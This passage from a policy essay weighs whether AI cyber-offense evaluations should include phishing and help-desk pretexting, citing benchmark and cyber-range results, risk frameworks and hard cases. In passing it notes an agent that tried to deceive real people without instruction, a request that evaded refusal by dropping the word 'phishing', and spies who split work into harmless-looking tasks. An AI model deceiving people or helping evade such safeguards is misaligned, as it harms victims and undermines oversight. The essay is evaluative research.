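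The technical results have changed greatly since then. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 22 short challenges in the same three areas that DeepMind had used. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100 percent in both exploitation and network attacks, but only 52 percent in evading detection. Gemini was tested on different challenges, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the difference between 6 and 100 percent is too large for that to matter much.

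Irregular also has a harder test that uses real, current software with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, but none in the hardest group. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. During the test, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote code to exploit it. The flaw let anyone who could reach a server running that database over a network run their own commands on it. Unlike the company in the server story, the owner of such a server had no fix to install.

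*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines the jump in cyber capabilities with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earlier that year. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw.

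Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 organizations reported 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a software library that people had already checked very thoroughly.

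According to Epoch AI's descriptions, one benchmark in its index concerns defense, and the others cover technical attacks or the command-line skills behind them. None tests whether a model can deceive people. A model that became much better at impersonating people would score no higher, so the seven-month jump can't show whether deception improved faster or slower than exploitation.

Even some of the exploitation tests have become too easy. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. It scored 42.4 percent on another test, ExploitGym, but its creators told Epoch that only 60 to 70 percent of the test's flaws could be exploited in the required way. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, citing the model's ability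 to find previously unknown flaws.

### Attacks that start inside the network

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI agents can carry out a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten.

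AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At the salary Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, a human expert would earn $50 in about 12 minutes.

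AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same to a real company. It is still very strong evidence that AI can now do much of what skilled people used to do inside a network.

Models that anyone can download are also improving. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 started with initial access to the network.

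That starting point is usual for AISI's early ranges, including The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says these ranges test attacks on networks "where initial access has already been gained". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise says the attacks begin at initial network access. When AISI had agents attack its own research platform, it assumed an attacker who could already run commands on a developer's machine.

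*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes exploitation and password theft in *The Last Ones*, but both happen after the attacker has a foothold. Other tests, such as Irregular's, cover breaking in through software. Neither kind of test covers the help-desk call, so a tester can measure how well a model exploits a server and moves around a network without finding out whether it could talk a clerk into resetting a password. Deception can still occur in a technical test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent in one such test that tried to deceive real people without being instructed to.

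Starting tests inside the network is useful because AISI can compare models on the same task, and the results apply however the attacker got in. But as models get better at the later phases, an attack depends more on getting in. If AI cut the cost of every phase except delivery by 90 percent, delivery's share of the total cost would rise from 8 to 47 percent. Likewise, once the later phases almost always work, the whole attack's chance of success is close to the chance of getting in.

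An attacker could also get in by exploiting software, and the 2026 results suggest that AI would help greatly with that. So this reasoning supports treating initial access as more important, but it doesn't show that deception is the best way to gain it. Comparing the two methods would require testing the same model on both.

*The Offensive Frontier*, by the consulting firm Booz Allen, scores how far a model gets along the kill chain, with initial access as a separate stage, and runs the test both with and without login credentials. The difference between the two results would show how much a password, including one obtained by phishing, helps an AI attacker. It wouldn't show how easily the model could have obtained the password on its own.

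## The case for counting only technical exploitation

The view that cyber offense excludes deceiving people is mostly implied by how companies define cyber risk, and few people argue for it outright. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds at which AI companies say a model's cyber abilities call for extra safeguards. Amazon's is the most clearly technical. It covers only finding valuable new software flaws and automating attacks on them. Anthropic's, in the version the paper examined, gives unknown flaws, complex malware and hard-to-detect network intrusions as examples. Google's refers to "high-impact cyber attacks" without naming a method. None of the three mentions phishing, but only Amazon's wording rules it out.

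Some tests also imply that only technical exploitation counts as cyber offense. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) measures cyber offense partly through skill challenges in web penetration, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) and cryptography. It also has AI agents attack 32 simulated environments on their own. The ability to trick help desk staff into granting access would not raise a model's score on the skill challenges.

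A definition isn't an argument, but four arguments could justify this one. The people who supply their premises don't always accept the conclusion.

### Phishing was already cheap and effective

One argument is that AI adds little to phishing, because criminals could already do it cheaply and well, whereas finding and exploiting software flaws took rare skill. Guru and colleagues call spear phishing a commodity technique, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months. Neither group concludes that testers should ignore phishing.

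OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* suggests a stronger version of this argument. It says that criminals who use AI for phishing and other tasks don't need the most advanced models, because mid-tier ones already help. If so, a safeguard on the newest model does little to hinder a phisher, who can use an older one. The researchers in the German university trial ran small models on their own hardware, so no AI company could have stopped them by closing an account.

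The best answer is that only the crudest phishing was easy. Suppose three criminals who speak only English want to phone the help desks of 200 Japanese companies in one weekend. They must first find an employee to impersonate at each company. Then they need several callers who speak fluent Japanese, know how an office worker would talk to a technician, and are willing to commit a crime. Such callers are scarce too, and an AI system with a convincing voice could replace them all.

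In their case study of phishing, Jackson and colleagues divide AI's effect into more realistic content, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume. The claim that phishing was already easy is most convincing for content, because people could always write a plausible email, and least convincing for targeting and volume together, because researching 10,000 people by hand would take years.

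This answer shows that AI could relieve a real shortage, but not how much it has. Trials have measured the savings on emails, but none has tested AI callers on working help-desk staff. The gains in exploitation are large and well documented, which is a good reason to spend more on testing it. But they would justify spending nothing on testing deception only if someone had shown that the gains there were small.

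Opponents may also worry that every recent model would cross a threshold for phishing, since AI matched human experts at writing phishing emails in 2024. But counting phishing as cyber offense doesn't determine how high the threshold should be. Models could exploit simple flaws by early 2025, and this didn't make them dangerous by OpenAI's standard. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the "High" level at automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. For deception, a reasonably hardened target might be a help desk that calls employees back on the number in their file before resetting anything.

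### Marginal risk

This first argument uses a standard called marginal risk, which comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper is about whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computers. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow.

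Their method has six steps, which also work for a different comparison, between a criminal with AI and one without. Here they are for AI-run calls to help desks:

1. **Identify the threat.** A small criminal gang uses an AI voice to impersonate employees and request password resets.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People already make such calls, and pretexting begins about 6 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data.
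3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Some companies call employees back or ask a manager to approve resets. Email filters are no help.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** This means finding out how many more resets the gang would get with AI, or how much cheaper each would be.
5. **Consider how easily defenders could respond.** A call-back rule would stop human and AI callers alike, provided the staff follow it.
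6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The answer depends on how good AI voices become and how many companies adopt the rule.

The analysis stops at step 4 because nobody has published the measurement. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar gap in a 2023 study by Hazell on using language models for spear phishing. Hazell described the threat clearly but didn't analyze whether AI could help attackers get past the protections built into email services and operating systems. Six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed were incomplete in some way, including one on cybersecurity. They stress that incomplete studies aren't necessarily flawed, but that they aren't enough to show added risk. By the same reasoning, a missing measurement doesn't show that the added risk is small.

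They also applied the method to automated detection of software flaws, and rated the marginal risk of open models as low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, and defenders could use AI to find and fix flaws first. That judgment was reasonable in early 2024, but by late 2026 AI models were finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

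This is a problem for opponents who rely on marginal risk. If developers had used marginal risk in 2024 to decide what belonged in cyber offense, they might have left out the ability that opponents now consider central. They would then have had no tests ready when that ability improved. Marginal risk is probably more useful for setting thresholds and choosing safeguards, which developers can revise for each model, than for deciding what to test.

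A year later, the standard favored counting attacks on people. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) rated kinds of attack on a four-level scale, from no demonstrated effect of AI to large-scale use in the real world. Attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfakes, got the highest rating, while most AI-driven attacks on software were still research demonstrations. But the scale measures how widely attackers use AI, not how much it helps them. Guo and colleagues also cite reported increases of 135 percent in social engineering and 260 percent in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT, but the timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. Their finding about software is out of date, since Anthropic disclosed the AI-run espionage campaign seven months later.

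Results also depend on the baseline. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each new model with earlier AI systems, instead of with what people can do without AI, can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. For example, suppose five successive models each cut the cost of a phishing campaign by 20 percent. A developer who worries only when a single model halves the cost would approve all five, although the campaign would then cost about a third of the original amount.

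OpenAI avoids this problem when choosing which abilities to track. It requires a risk to be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same outcome with the tools available in, for example, 2021. An outcome can be new in its scale, its cost or the kind of attacker who can cause it. Deceiving one clerk would not qualify, but making 10,000 individually researched calls in a night might. OpenAI does allow for a moving baseline when it sets safeguards. It may adjust them if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards remain stricter.

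Under OpenAI's criteria, phishing is more likely to fail on severity than on novelty. The *Preparedness Framework* covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Reaching $200 billion would take more than 30 thefts the size of the $6.3 billion one at Binance in October 2026. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules, sets a much lower threshold. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Binance theft, in which a fake job interview gave the attackers a way in, was about six times that financial threshold. Nobody has shown that an AI model contributed materially to the deception, but the losses show that an attack of this kind can be severe enough to meet the lower threshold.

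### Different attacks need different remedies

A second argument is that deception and exploitation need different defenses. Companies stop phishing with secure logins and procedures for checking who is calling. They stop exploitation by patching software, and AI companies can help by restricting what their models will do. If a cyber offense category is meant to trigger safeguards on AI models, perhaps it should cover only attacks those safeguards can stop.

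Much of the reasoning for this case comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that the best defenses against phishing are email scanners and blocklists of web addresses, which work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the message. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they make a related case for resilience, meaning defenses spread across society. They consider attempts to keep AI capabilities out of the wrong hands brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint.

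They apply this reasoning to misuse in general, however, not just to phishing. Patching also happens outside the AI model, so the location of the remedy doesn't separate deception from exploitation. Remedies differ within exploitation too. A company can patch a known flaw, but nobody can patch one that the software's maker hasn't discovered. Nobody proposes putting these flaws in different hazard categories for that reason.

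Defenders also plan for both kinds of attack together. The security team that installs patches usually has a say in how employees log in, and money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how much each defense raises an attacker's costs across the whole attack chain, so that defenders can compare them. A company can't make that comparison if AI developers report how well their models exploit servers but not how well those models deceive people.

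A test can also be useful when the developer has no good safeguard. Suppose a developer finds before release that its model persuades trained help-desk staff to reset a password in three calls out of ten. It could warn companies to change their reset rules, and could delay the voice feature while they do. Such a warning may matter even more for deception than for exploitation, because a software maker can write one patch for all its customers, but every company has to change its own help desk.

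*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgment. That seems right for deception. Making a model refuse to write emails would be absurd, but limiting how many automated phone calls a new customer can make might work well.

### A phishing email looks like an ordinary email

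The third argument, also from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. A phishing email might tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The harm lies in the attachment, which the model had no access to when it wrote the email. Opponents of inclusion can add that a threshold for phishing would be pointless, because the developer couldn't enforce any resulting safeguard.

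The 2024 trial supports the factual claim, since dropping the word "phishing" from the request was usually enough to get the email.

But how hard a capability is to control doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. If a model were extremely good at obtaining passwords by telephone and no filter could recognize the calls, that would be a reason for more concern. Testers can also check a model for phishing ability even if nobody can recognize phishing in use, because they set the goal of the test.

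The argument would also exclude much technical exploitation. Kapoor and colleagues observe that asking a model to find flaws in software isn't necessarily misuse, so a developer has the same trouble telling legitimate requests from malicious ones. A programmer trying to fix a flaw and a thief trying to exploit it may paste in the same code. Developers haven't concluded from this that exploitation is outside cyber offense.

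Technical exploitation has fewer legitimate users than persuasive writing does. Guru and colleagues describe a program through which Anthropic lets security professionals do defensive work that its safeguards might otherwise block. No company could run a similar program for everyone with a reason to write a persuasive email.

However, a developer can look beyond a single email. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that it is much easier to identify misuse afterward, from an account's hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it arrives. Anyone might ask for one email about a deadline. It is more suspicious if the same account asks for 300 such emails, each from a different invented supplier, along with a copy of a company's login page. AI agents may make misuse easier to spot, because an agent that runs a whole campaign handles the fake page as well as the message. Attackers can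 respond by dividing the work among several accounts or models, much as the spies who used Claude divided theirs into harmless-looking tasks.

The claim about attachments also fits email better than phone calls, because the call to the help desk involves no malicious attachment or separate web page. The false identity is the harmful part, and a model speaking as an employee has at least some of the relevant context if its input shows that the employee is invented or impersonated.

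### Admitting deception lets in all fraud

The last argument is that counting deception would make the category too broad. If deceiving a clerk counts as a cyber hazard, deceiving a pensioner, investor or voter might too. The category would then cover so much that nobody would know what to do when its threshold was crossed.

Kapoor and colleagues give this worry some support by complaining that researchers discussing the cybersecurity risks of open models often lump different threats together. They list spear phishing and voice-cloning scams separately from cybersecurity, which implies a narrower boundary, although they don't argue for one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* implies a similar boundary. It defines cyber offense with examples such as finding flaws, generating exploits and scaling up attacks, and puts the "strategic distortion of human behavior" under a separate heading,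 harmful manipulation.

Meta shows that the category can expand this far. According to Jackson and colleagues, one of Meta's three cyber outcomes is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Its example is "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends a victim over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. The scammer doesn't need to enter anyone's computer system. MITRE's new entry on Social Engineering is similarly broad.

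The best answer is to include only deception that gains unauthorized access to a system or account. This covers pretext calls to a help desk and fake login pages, but excludes pig butchering, fraudulent bank transfers and election propaganda. It also answers the objection that the argument for including attacks on people would justify including too much, because a technique would no longer qualify just by being listed in an attack catalogue.

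Opponents can reply that persuasion is the same skill whatever its purpose. A model that persuades a clerk to reset a password could presumably persuade a pensioner to move her savings, so a developer can't measure one ability without measuring the other. This is probably true to some extent, but programming is also a general skill, and developers don't treat all of it as cyber offense just because some of it produces exploits. They test whether a model can break into something, and they could test deception the same way.

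The limit leaves out some serious harms. AI-assisted fraud against pensioners, for example, might do more total damage than AI-assisted calls to help desks. Meta's approach at least ensures that somebody sets a threshold for such fraud, but a threshold under another heading would do that just as well.

### Positions in between

Someone who finds both sides partly convincing has at least three other options.

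The first is to **count phishing only within tests of complete attacks**. A model would get no cyber score for writing a good lure, but deceiving an employee would count if it helped the model steal data from a simulated company. OpenAI's approach is close to this. Its "High" cyber threshold includes automating an operation from start to finish, which could begin with deceiving an employee. OpenAI explicitly mentions social engineering only under Long-range Autonomy, an area it is still researching. There, a model would carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed".

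Narayanan and Kapoor would apparently welcome such tests, even though they supply two of the arguments for a narrower boundary. They want early warning of AI systems that can automate a complex attack. Their example is a system that studies someone's social media profiles, writes a phishing email, takes over an account, steals information and hides the traces.

The weakness is that a model will take whichever route works. If the simulated company has an exploitable server, the model may break in that way and never contact an employee. The tester would record a complete success and learn nothing about deception. To avoid this, the tester would have to close the technical routes. Meta's first cyber outcome describes the right kind of target, a fully patched company that uses multi-factor authentication. But Meta links this outcome to the ability to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which usually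 have nobody to deceive.

Tests of complete attacks are also a poor measure of how much a model could help a human attacker with one step. The caller in the help-desk story might need only a convincing voice. A model could supply that and still fail every test that requires exploring the network afterward.

The second option is to **count phishing by its purpose**, which addresses the worry about fraud. The same email is cyber offense if the sender wants a login and fraud if the sender wants a payment. This rule is hard to apply to customers, who don't state their purposes, but easy to apply to tests, where the tester chooses the purpose. It also works with tests of complete attacks, which are a way to measure cyber offense rather than define it.

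The third option is to **give social engineering a category of its own**. Guo and colleagues do roughly this in their study, sorting attacks on systems by the steps of the kill chain and attacks on people by the attacker's goals and methods, while treating both as parts of cybersecurity. A separate category could apply the same tests of persuasion to help-desk calls, romance scams and propaganda, without anyone having to decide which of them count as cyber.

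OpenAI's history suggests a risk in this approach. The first version of its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a category alongside cybersecurity. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion outside the framework because the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It now handles them through usage rules and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

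The harmful manipulation category in the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers part of this subject, but OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before release. A pretexting call to a help desk distorts one clerk's behavior, so it could arguably fit the category, but it is nothing like those examples and not much like OpenAI's examples of cyber offense either. An AI model's ability to make such calls could therefore go untested under both categories.

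### Four hard cases

The table shows how the technical-only boundary and the three alternatives treat cases that are difficult for at least one of them.

| Case | Technical exploitation only | Within tests of complete attacks | By purpose | Category of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker phishes the password to a supplier's mailbox and uses it to redirect a payment | No | Yes, if the test includes taking over the mailbox | The phishing counts, the false invoice doesn't | Both deceptions go in the new category |
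| Caller gets a help desk to reset a password | No | Yes, if the test includes a help desk | Yes | New category |
| Remote worker gets hired under a false identity | No | Only if the worker goes on to attack the employer | Depends on whether the worker wants access or a salary | New category for the interview, none for the work |
| User pastes in an attacker's command | The code counts, the persuasion doesn't | Yes, if the test includes a user | Yes | Persuasion in the new category, code in cyber offense |

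**The stolen mailbox** case involves two deceptions with different aims. Counting by purpose separates them neatly, but leaves the step that loses the money outside cyber offense. Testing the complete attack would keep them together, which may be more realistic, since the false invoice is convincing mainly because it comes from the supplier's real address. Under the technical-only boundary, the answer depends on how the attacker got the mailbox. If they had exploited a flaw in the supplier's email server, the break-in would count, although the victim would receive the same invoice and lose the same amount.

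The help-desk reset is the easiest case to classify by purpose, because the attacker wants a login and gets one. It is also the strongest case against counting only technical exploitation, which would leave out an intrusion that can end in the same ransom demand as an attack on a server. Tests of complete attacks include it in principle, but the simulated networks that the British government's AI Security Institute has described in most detail start with the attacker already inside.

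An attack that persuades a user to paste and run a command is hard to classify. Many people would call it technical because the user runs the attacker's code, but the attacker exploits no flaw in the software. MITRE advises defenders to watch for users who run commands copied from chats, support tickets or emails, which combines evidence about a conversation with evidence about a computer. If social engineering were a separate category, one test would cover the persuasion and another the code, and neither would show whether the model could do both well enough for the attack to work. The code may be a single line that any competent programmer could write, in which case the persuasion is the difficult part.

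No position handles the case of the remote worker well. Jackson and colleagues mention North Korean operatives with minimal coding ability who use AI to keep engineering jobs at large American companies. AI may help with the interview, but it also does the daily work that keeps the employer from becoming suspicious. Tests of persuasion and tests of exploitation would both miss that help, because the work is ordinary programming.

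The worker's access isn't obviously unauthorized, either. The employer issued the login deliberately, though it would have refused if it had known who the worker was. If that makes the access unauthorized, then an applicant who invents a university degree also gains unauthorized access, and few people would call that cyber offense. Counting by purpose avoids this result, because the applicant wants a job, not a way into the company's systems. But some false workers also want only the salary, while others intend to copy the company's source code, and both may give the same answers at the interview.
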